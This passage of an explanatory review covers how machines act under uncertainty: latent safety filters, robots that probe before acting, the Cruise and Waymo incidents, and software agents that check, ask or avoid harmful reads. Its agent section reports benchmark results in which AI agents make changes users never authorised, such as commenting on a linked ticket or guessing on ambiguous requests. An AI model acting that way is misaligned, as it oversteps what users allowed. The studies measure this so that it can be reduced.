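The latent can lack information that is visible in the camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a ball that moves through a maze with a randomly placed block, which the images show. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The filter on the world model's latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.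 The encoder had been trained to make its next latent predictable, which it could do without encoding the block's position.

A filter that cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one must refuse both or accept both. Mootz and colleagues measure how much caution this makes unavoidable. They group similar combinations of latent and action, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose group also contains an unsafe one. If a group contains nine safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that gives one answer per group can avoid the unsafe action only by refusing all ten. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while accepting no unsafe action in the data. A filter that makes finer distinctions within a group can refuse fewer safe actions.

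They compared three ways of using the safety labels. The first uses them only to train a classifier on the finished world model, the second also uses them to train the world model, and the third adds a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Filter uses | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
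|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent trained partly on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Latent of a separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The calibration worked on average, but the filter on the world model's latent accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block, more than seven times the overall rate. This serious weakness did not show in the average because most unsafe actions led to collisions unrelated to the block, and the filters could predict many of these from the ball's position and speed. The same could happen to any calibrated filter if the hidden quantity causes only a small share of the failures in the calibration data.

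With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and collisions with the block fell from 11% to 1% of runs. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. A separate encoder can recover only what is in the images, so it would not help the robot detect the wax's temperature or the bottle's contents.

### Robots that lift, press and nudge

If no camera can show a property, the robot may be able to feel it. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) recommends lifting an object a few millimetres to judge its weight, tilting it to feel whether something moves inside, or pressing it gently to measure its stiffness. The robot should choose the contact for which the competing explanations predict different results. *LEAF* (2026) instructs AI agents that control robots to run a small, reversible test before any action that is hard to undo. The test must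 also follow the rules of the task. For example, if the robot may perform an action only once, it may not use that action as a test.

The clearest evidence that such a probe can improve safety comes from a robot that hands objects to people. The robot must find out whether the person has a firm grip before it commits to letting go. A hand that brushes the object from below can produce the same upward force as one that holds it. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) therefore had the robot move the object slightly up and down. A firm grip resists both movements, while a hand just touching the object from below resists only the downward one.

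The robot models the resistance with two numbers, one for upward and one for downward motion, and keeps a probability distribution over both. Ten times a second, it compares 11 small vertical movements and picks the one that best balances expected information against distance. It lets go only when it calculates a 99% probability that the person can support half the object's weight and push back with half a newton in either direction.

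Twelve blindfolded people each received ten objects with each method, from a set of 30. The probing robot let go at the right time in 97.5% of handovers. A robot that released the object after any sufficiently strong contact succeeded in 67.5%, and one that waited until the person carried most of the weight succeeded in 65.0%. Some participants found the probing robot slow. The experiment did not test a robot that used the same model without the probing movements, so part of the improvement may come from the stricter rule for letting go.

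A probe also costs time, and its result can be ambiguous. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nudge Before You Push*, developed a patrol robot that may push boxes of up to 3 kg out of its way but must go around heavier ones or call a person. Before pushing, it nudges the box and measures the resistance. In simulation, its planner nudges an unfamiliar box only if

p × (cost of detour − cost of pushing) × R > cost of nudging

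where p is the probability that the box is light enough and R is roughly the number of future patrols on which the robot can use the answer. Suppose half the boxes are light, pushing saves 5 seconds over a detour, and a nudge takes 7.4 seconds. For a single patrol, the expected saving is only 2.5 seconds, so the robot should take the detour. If the box will probably stay for four patrols, the saving is 10 seconds and the nudge is worthwhile.

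In simulated patrols, a robot that simply tried to push boxes approved 55.5% of the heavy ones by mistake. Nudging a box once and using both touch and camera reduced the error rate to 2.9%, compared with 4.3% using the camera alone. Requiring two nudges to agree lowered the error rate to 1.0%, but the robot then saved less travel.

On real hardware, the robot used a simpler rule based on peak force and correctly judged two identical-looking boxes, weighing 1.47 and 5.30 kg, in 15 of 20 trials. The resistance the probe measures depends on friction as well as weight, so the robot wrongly approved the heavy box twice on a plastic floor and rejected the light one three times on carpet.

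A four-legged robot has a further problem, because testing the ground makes it less stable. In *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain*, Medeiros, Dessy and colleagues (2025) had a robot press on each new foothold with the forces it expected to need in the next stride. If the ground gives way, the robot pulls back its foot and tries another spot. It has to stay balanced on its other three legs in case the ground collapses, which limits how hard it can press. Medeiros and colleagues gave priority to balance and note that the test force may therefore be slightly lower than required. A foothold could then pass the test and still fail under the full load.

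None of these robots uses a latent safety filter. Their designers decided in advance whether to test grip, weight or the strength of the ground. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) combines probing with a world model. A robot first pours a little of an unknown liquid to infer its viscosity, and the world model then uses that value to plan the real pour. But here too, people chose the variable and built it into the model, and the aim is to pour the right amount rather than to filter unsafe actions.

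*Neuro Inspired Robotics* points out that probes also provide training data that passive demonstrations rarely contain. For the rice robot, this data could be recordings in which it lifts each bottle before tilting it, with touch readings among the model's inputs. The latent might then distinguish full bottles from empty ones. But the robot would choose to lift a bottle only if its planner considered what it could learn from lifting it, and the filters in Kim and colleagues' experiments do not plan to gather information.

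## Driverless cars: a manoeuvre based on a wrong estimate, and the cost of asking for confirmation

Driverless taxis face the same problem. Their software has to judge the situation from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and other sensors, and often has to act within a fraction of a second. Remote staff can help when the software is unsure, but only if the car can wait for them. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, moved when it should have stayed still. In 2025 cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to answer.

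Single incidents like these show how a failure can happen, but not how often. Rivers notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that, by Waymo's own figures, its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That comparison leaves out blocked streets and wrong turns into closed lanes unless they lead to a serious crash.

### A person under the car

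On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver crossed a junction in San Francisco side by side. A pedestrian crossing the road ahead against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Cruise (2024) released a report that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table is based on Exponent's timeline.

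| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph | Predicted that neither would enter the car's path |
| −0.78 | She landed in the car's lane, with the car 21.5 feet from the point of impact | Did not yet brake |
| −0.25 | The car was travelling at 19.1 mph | Detected an obstacle ahead, braked and steered right |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph | Registered a side impact |
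| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Continued braking |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | Chose to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moved off with her underneath | Carried out the pull-over, at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Her body was resisting the car's movement | Detected a mismatch between the wheels and began to stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, about 20 feet farther on | Remained stopped |

After a collision, the software estimated what the car had hit and which side of the car had been struck, to choose between an emergency stop and pulling over. It located the impact using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software was designed to respond to a side impact by stopping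 the car in the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response did not require it to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software calculated that the car still had to pull over.

The software chose a manoeuvre that suited its best guess about the position of the object the car had hit, as a certainty-equivalent controller would. Cruise had planned for the worst case about the type of object, however, by having the software treat everything other than a vehicle as a possible person. The response was therefore unaffected when the software stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person about 0.3 seconds before the impact.

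Other sensors had recorded evidence against that guess. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

The car finally stopped because of evidence from the manoeuvre itself. As the pedestrian's body resisted the movement, one wheel began to turn differently from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. But the car committed itself when it moved off, and this evidence appeared only afterwards, too late to prevent the dragging.

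### Whether the car could have waited

The car could have stayed still. Its software could respond with an emergency stop, and the car had stopped for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. According to Koopman, remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, according to notes from a later internal interview. If the car had waited a few seconds longer, someone could have told it not to move.

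Exponent and Koopman disagree about how to judge the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman emphasises Exponent's calculation that the car could have avoided any contact by braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane. They agree about what should have happened next. Exponent writes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from remote staff before moving, because its software had recently lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit.

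Waiting after every collision would also cause problems, because a stationary car blocks traffic, may hold up an ambulance and can be hit from behind. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing emergency responders and adding to congestion. Cruise redacted its reasons for choosing acceptable pull-over areas, so outsiders cannot tell how it weighed these problems against the risk of moving.

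A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the additional harm from moving in that case, and c the cost of staying still until someone has checked. If the check is reliable and the car can still pull over afterwards, waiting is better when

p × H > c

Suppose dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. A one-minute check is then worthwhile if p is above one in 100,000. p may be lower than that after a scrape with another car, but it is far higher after the car hits something that isn't a vehicle and loses sight of it near the front bumper. c is higher on a fast road, where a stationary car is more likely to be hit, so the car may have to move sooner. This collision happened on a street with a 25 mph limit, and the car had nothing to gain from moving because it was already in the outermost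 lane.

Cruise could therefore have required a check only after certain collisions. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes a narrower remedy: an update to the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems. Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. When it filed the report, Cruise had installed the update only on its supervised test fleet, and it committed to updating the driverless fleet before resuming driverless operations. It did not explain whether the new software located impacts more accurately or just kept the car still more often when the location was uncertain.

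Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such collision every two years and about five a year. A large fleet could therefore regularly encounter a fault that few test programmes would cover enough miles to reveal.

### Dark traffic signals and a queue of questions

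On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a confirmation check before it proceeds. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog, so some answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

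On an ordinary day, a car that asks for confirmation delays its passengers by a few seconds and may prevent a crash. The delay can be much longer when many cars ask at once. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or staff, but suppose ten people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, staff can start on nearly every one immediately. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. Even if requests then fall back to five a minute, the staff need about 13 more minutes to clear the queue.

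Each car's decision to ask can look sensible on its own and still cause a long total delay for the others. In this example, one extra request takes up three seconds of the whole team's time, which delays every car that joins the queue behind it by the same amount. If 200 cars join before the queue clears, the total delay is ten minutes. The theorems on asking a mentor guarantee a low average rate of questions, but that does not prevent this delay, because a power cut makes all the cars unsure at the same time.

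Waiting cars can also cause further delays. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately instead of as part of a fleet.

Most of the cars were probably asking about the same thing, so one piece of shared information could have replaced many separate answers. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and the software fails to see one lit signal in 10,000. When a car sees no light, the signal is about equally likely to be dark or lit, so asking makes sense. But if the car knows that 90% of the signals in its area have lost power, a signal that appears dark is more than 99.99% likely to be dark.

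Waymo made a change of this kind when it began to send its whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It also promised to improve its emergency planning and its training for first responders. During the power cut itself, it paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. A car waiting for help at the kerb disrupts others much less than one standing in a junction.

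Fewer checks also mean that the cars rely more on their own judgement. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where a car that correctly identified the signal as dark could still have missed an officer's gesture. Waymo later had to recall its cars for a similar fault. Rivers reports that some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and that Waymo had corrected the software before filing the recall in November 2026. Neither the company statement nor the press report links this fault to the changes made after the power cut.

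### Closed freeway lanes

The other recall Waymo filed that day concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. The company had tried to solve this problem earlier in the year. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

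Waymo gave two possible causes but did not state how many events each explained. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and others may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better information can help in the first case, but not when a car has detected the closure and ranked another hazard above it, and nothing would prompt such a car to request confirmation.

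The remedy addressed both causes. New software recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it *might* be in one, which gave the sensors and remote staff more time. Waymo improved its advance information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

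The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

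Less is known about why these later incidents happened. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall filing, which describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This describes what the cars did, but not whether their sensors missed the cones, their information about closures was out of date or their software gave priority to something else. After the spring incidents, Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* had criticised the company for relying on hasty corrections. The entries on 9 November, three days after another update, fit that criticism but do not show what was wrong with the update.

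The incidents were also clustered, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so 11 incidents may represent far fewer independent failures. If the fleet quickly shares a warning from the first car to enter a closure, the other cars can avoid the lane without recognising the cones or asking anyone.

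On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all five areas where it was available, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued to operate on city streets. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November the company still had no permanent fix for the closed-lane problem. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

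## Software agents that check before they change anything

In a software agent, a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for instance to search a mailbox, query a database or edit a file. Each call returns text, which the model reads before choosing the next call. Unlike a driverless car, whose cameras keep recording no matter what its software does, the agent gets information only from the user's request and what it looks up.

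*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) compares an agent that lacks information to a person who sees only one face of a Rubik's Cube. Thinking harder about that face won't reveal the others. Rotating the whole cube reveals them without changing the puzzle, but turning a single layer changes it. Designers can tell an agent to make whichever call has the highest value of information, but the agent can choose only among the tools they gave it.

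### Calls that an agent can and cannot undo

A read-only call, such as a search, returns information and is supposed to change nothing. An agent can undo a reversible change, such as renaming a file, but not an irreversible one, such as sending an email. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a class of changes that a later action can compensate for, which would include a purchase that the shop will refund. Read-only calls are the natural way for an agent to probe, and it usually commits itself when it makes a change it cannot undo.

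CASEL is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and sets how closely each call is checked. Suppose a web search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, a wrong search causes harm of 0.05 and a wrong transfer 0.9, so the expected harm is 0.01 for the search and 0.18 for the transfer. A check that catches 58% of errors would prevent about 0.006 of expected harm on the search and 0.10 on the transfer. If the check itself has a burden of 0.02 on the same scale, only the transfer is worth checking, although the agent's uncertainty is the same for both.

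The class of a call also determines which checks are possible. CASEL can test a reversible change on a copy of the system first, while a serious irreversible one may need a person's approval. In a simulation of 20-step tasks, CASEL allowed a seriously harmful error in 7.0% of runs, compared with 14.8% for a rule that considered only the chance of error and ran with the same amount of computing. A simpler rule, which ranked calls by expected harm, allowed one in 5.8% of runs but sent 45% more calls to a person than CASEL did. The simulation assumes that approval removes 96% of errors, but someone who approves requests without reading them would catch far fewer.

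### Changes that nobody asked for

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed what the user has authorised. Their benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes that the request allows. A program replays the agent's calls and flags every change not on the list.

Eleven models attempted each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, and a test that checked only the goal would have counted those runs as successes. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models sent the reply but also commented on a linked support ticket.

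The 12.8% figure mostly reflects guessing. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails have that subject. The agent should ask for clarification, so the benchmark sets no goal for these tasks and counts every run as successful. In 192 of these runs (38.8%), the agents changed something without asking, and those 192 make up most of the 252 runs behind the 12.8% figure. On the clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

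Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.5%, and was also the most likely to ask an unnecessary question when the task was clear.

People do not always agree on what a request authorises. Three volunteers judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's labels. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and in 72 of those cases the majority agreed with the benchmark.

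Huang and colleagues also told three models to stop and ask before any change that would reach outsiders or affect something the user had not named. This cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the models met the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often. Part of that drop may be due to the test, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that asked for confirmation on a clear task therefore failed it. With a real user, the same question might only cause a short delay.

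### Edits based on an outdated view

An agent can also choose the right change and apply it in the wrong place. Suppose it reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but another program adds a line at the top before the edit takes effect. The agent's information about the file is now out of date, so the edit overwrites the wrong lines, and the tool reports success.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 edits to 224 program files. When the lines had shifted by one, edits that gave line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files without any error message. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, because the tool refused them unless the text matched exactly one place. However, only 18% of these edits went through when the file had changed. An agent whose edit is refused knows to read the file again, which it would have no reason to do after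 a silent error.

Althoubi also built a checker for commands that an agent enters on the command line. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. Two of its tests, which check the syntax and whether the program exists, caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. These tests take a few thousandths of a second and need no language model. They cannot detect when a valid command isn't what the user wanted.

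### BLACKSWAN: looking for evidence against an action

To judge whether an action fits the user's purpose, an agent has to look for facts it may have missed. In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue that it should look for evidence against the action, since a wrong action often passes every check meant to confirm it. They named their procedure BLACKSWAN after Karl Popper's example of how one black swan can refute the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

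In their example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. Suppose the bill was $120 and the invitation lists the user and four guests. The procedure then works as follows:

1. **Draft.** The agent writes a short program that requests $24 from each guest. Because the program would change something, the system holds it back. Programs that only read run immediately.
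2. **Expect.** The model writes down what the program should achieve: everyone who attended will have an equal share to pay.
3. **Suspect.** The model lists up to five specific ways in which this could be false. It considers whether the action has the wrong target, leaves someone out, uses a wrong value, overlooks something already in the system or departs from the words of the request. Here it suspects that someone on the invitation did not come.
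4. **Test.** The agent investigates each suspicion with read-only calls, up to 50 per draft, and marks it as confirmed, dismissed or undecided. It searches the user's messages and finds that one guest cancelled.
5. **Decide.** If the agent has confirmed any suspicion, it writes a new draft, which goes through the same steps. The new program requests $30 from each of three guests. If the agent has confirmed none, the program runs.

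An agent that looked only for supporting evidence could have confirmed the amount on the bill and the names on the invitation, and still charged the guest who stayed home.

The model must finish listing its doubts before it makes any new calls. Otherwise, Oh and colleagues explain, it tends to list only doubts that seem easy to settle. When a draft would end the task, the model instead lists the parts of the request that may still be unfinished, because checking proposed changes cannot catch a change that the agent never proposed.

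BLACKSWAN was tested on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which an agent can make 457 kinds of call. The table shows the share of the 417 harder tasks that each method completed with the language model Qwen3.5-27B. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Method | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Advice learned from training tasks (ACE) | 65.5% | 56.3% |
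| Check that the conditions for an action hold (ACCORD) | 69.8% | 55.0% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

BLACKSWAN therefore beat the strongest alternative by 14.9 percentage points with thinking and by 25.2 without. The margin without thinking depends partly on how many worked examples the prompt contained. All methods in the table had one example. With three examples, ACCORD's result without thinking rose to about 69%, and BLACKSWAN with no examples still led every alternative by at least 9.3 points.

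A further experiment, also run without thinking, tested separately the effects of writing a list of checks in advance and of looking for errors. BLACKSWAN completed 81.6% of tasks in its normal form, which does both, and 76.0% when the model wrote the list but looked for evidence in favour of the action. Without a written list it completed about 73%, whichever kind of evidence it looked for. Looking for errors therefore helped only when the model had first written down what it would check.

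On three of the four language models tested, BLACKSWAN cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as an agent without checks and completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks. On the fourth, it raised the completion rate from 77.5% to 83.5%. Part of the cost comes from rewriting, since the procedure rejected more than half of all drafts.

BLACKSWAN can let a bad action through. Undecided suspicions do not block a draft, and after three rewrites the last draft runs even if the agent has confirmed a suspicion about it. The procedure produced an objection to the final action in only about a fifth of the runs that ended in failure.

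It also cannot settle what an ambiguous request means. If one guest came for a drink and left before the meal, the messages may show this without showing whether the user wants that guest to pay. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask the user when the same suspicion keeps coming back.

### When a question is worth its cost

Agents that ask too often take up the time the user hoped to save. Many designs therefore tell the agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replace the threshold with Howard's value of information, so the agent asks only if the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

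Suppose that forwarding the right one of Alice's two emails is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0, and interrupting the user subtracts 3. Asking the user is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, because the answer will settle which email is right.

| Chance that the newer email is right | Loss from sending the wrong one | Expected result of sending the newer one now | Gain from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
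| 80% | 0 | 8 | 2 | Send |
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 6 | Ask |
| 95% | 20 | 8.5 | 1.5 | Send |
| 95% | 100 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Ask |

No single confidence threshold works in every case, because the right choice also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that is 80% confident should send the email if a mistake would be harmless, but one that is 95% confident should still ask first if a mistake would do serious harm, such as when the other email contains confidential figures.

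In Dong and colleagues' system, a language model lists what the user might want, assigns a probability to each possibility, predicts the user's answers and estimates how each answer would change the probabilities. The system matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives' settings for each condition. It asked more questions when a wrong decision mattered more. With the same penalty per question, it kept asking for longer about a medical diagnosis, where a correct answer earned 10 points, than in an animal-guessing game, where a correct guess earned 1.

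The system did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, this rule should never do worse on average than acting at once, because the agent asks only when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. The loss suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions, and Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less reliable for medical diagnosis. The system also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination, as the tiger agent did when it valued the first sound at zero.

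Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured in *LHAW* how much asking questions helps agents in long tasks. They made 285 incomplete versions of existing benchmark tasks by removing important details from the instructions, and let agents question a simulated user. In one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on every task at least once in three attempts when the instructions were complete. With details missing, its success rate was 47% without questions and 78% with them. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs and gained about as much, 32 percentage points, but its gain per question was less than half as large.

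The agents also adjusted how often they asked questions based on a rough description of the user's availability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a very busy one. With fewer questions, its gain in completed steps fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points.

### How late a question can still help

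The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati and colleagues describe an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They propose that if 40% of the work so far depends on the missing fact and the agent cannot redo it, an answer now can have at most 60% of the value it would have had at the start.

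To test this, the researchers supplied missing facts at fixed points in a task. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts. The tool tasks required agents to combine several online services, and the code tasks required them to repair software.

| Missing fact | Told after 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
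| Data source, tool tasks | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code tasks | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, code tasks | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal helped mainly at the beginning, while learning which data to use still helped a little halfway through. Agents can sometimes find the right data by exploring, but an agent with the wrong goal may have to discard most of its work. In Gulati and colleagues' code results, even an answer after 90% of the work was better than no answer, which contradicts their conclusion that answers in the second half of a task are worse than none. Each result comes from only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

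When the agents could choose whether and when to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions of simulated office work per model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the tool tasks, asking about the goal that late would not have helped much. On the office tasks, timing made little measurable difference because the agents usually failed even with complete instructions.

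### Records that an agent should leave unread

BLACKSWAN and the studies of questions assume that gathering information may take time or money but does no other harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Donghua Zhang, 2026) tests whether agents notice when this is false. It uses 60 short stories in which an agent may read some records and then travel back in time once to change the past. Under one rule, reading a record only provides information, but under the other, whatever the agent has read must remain true, so reading a record can prevent the agent from changing the fact it describes.

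In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head that it leaves behind seven times out of ten. The agent can go back and load the head onto the van. It must also send the troupe to the right gate, which is listed in a parade notice. The agent always succeeds if it reads the notice and loads the head without looking at a photo of the storage room. If it looks at the photo first, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still in storage. The locking rule then prevents the agent from loading it, so the overall chance of success falls to 30%.

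An agent could do well in such stories just by reading less, so Zhang included 15 stories in which the agent has to read a record that locks nothing it needs, and 15 in which a record locks a fact but is still worth reading. In the other 30, the best plan leaves a "trap" record unread. A program calculates the best plan for every story.

Five models each played all 30 trap stories 12 times under each rule. Zhang also tested a reminder that reading a record can make some changes impossible. It appeared either once in the rule or under every record, with no indication of which records were traps.

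| Model | Trap read, no reminder | Trap read, one reminder | Trap read, reminder on every record | Success if reading is harmless | Success if reading locks | Success if reading locks, reminder on every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 1% | 0% | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 3% | 94% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 27% | 6% | 94% | 76% | 89% |
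| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 27% | 1% | 94% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 71% | 70% | 73% | 45% | 47% |
| Best plan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 67%, although the best plan loses only three points. The model read the trap more often when reading was harmful (56%) than when it was harmless (41%).

Most of the models seem to have understood the rule. After a trap record had blocked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted that change. Sonnet attempted it about two fifths of the time, but nearly always said it would fail. The models also kept reading the records they needed, so they had not simply misjudged how much to read. They knew what a record would lock but did not consider this before opening it. A reminder next to each record corrected this in every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the five.

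The exact rates depend on the wording. When Zhang reworded the locking rule, Sonnet read the trap in 77% of runs and its success rate fell to 51%. Zhang did not test whether reminders on every record would also stop agents from reading records worth the loss of an option.

### Why free information can still do harm

The theorem that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected result assumes that the same actions remain available afterwards, so these results do not contradict it. Another of Zhang's stories shows how the two effects combine. In it, a set of calligraphy scrolls needs a frame and a booked wall. There is a 30% chance that someone has already had the scrolls framed and a 60% chance that someone has booked the wall, and the agent can arrange only one of these itself. If it has the scrolls framed without reading anything, it succeeds 60% of the time.

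Suppose the agent first looks at the framer's photo. If the scrolls are already framed, it can book the wall and be certain of success. If they are not, it can still have them framed, but only if reading locks nothing:

Reading is harmless: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

Reading locks: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30

The information alone raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points, as the theorem allows, but losing the option then lowers it by 42. In one run, Haiku worked out that it would succeed 60% of the time without reading, and that a photo of unframed scrolls would make the task impossible. It opened the photo without comparing the two plans.

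Time travel makes the drawbacks of looking unusually clear, but Zhang also describes real observations that have side effects. A medical or chemical test may use up the only sample, which rules out any other test. Opening a message may send a read receipt, which may change how the sender acts. Some knowledge is dangerous in itself, for example because others could misuse it. Liu and colleagues add that questioning another agent may change the behaviour the question was meant to reveal.

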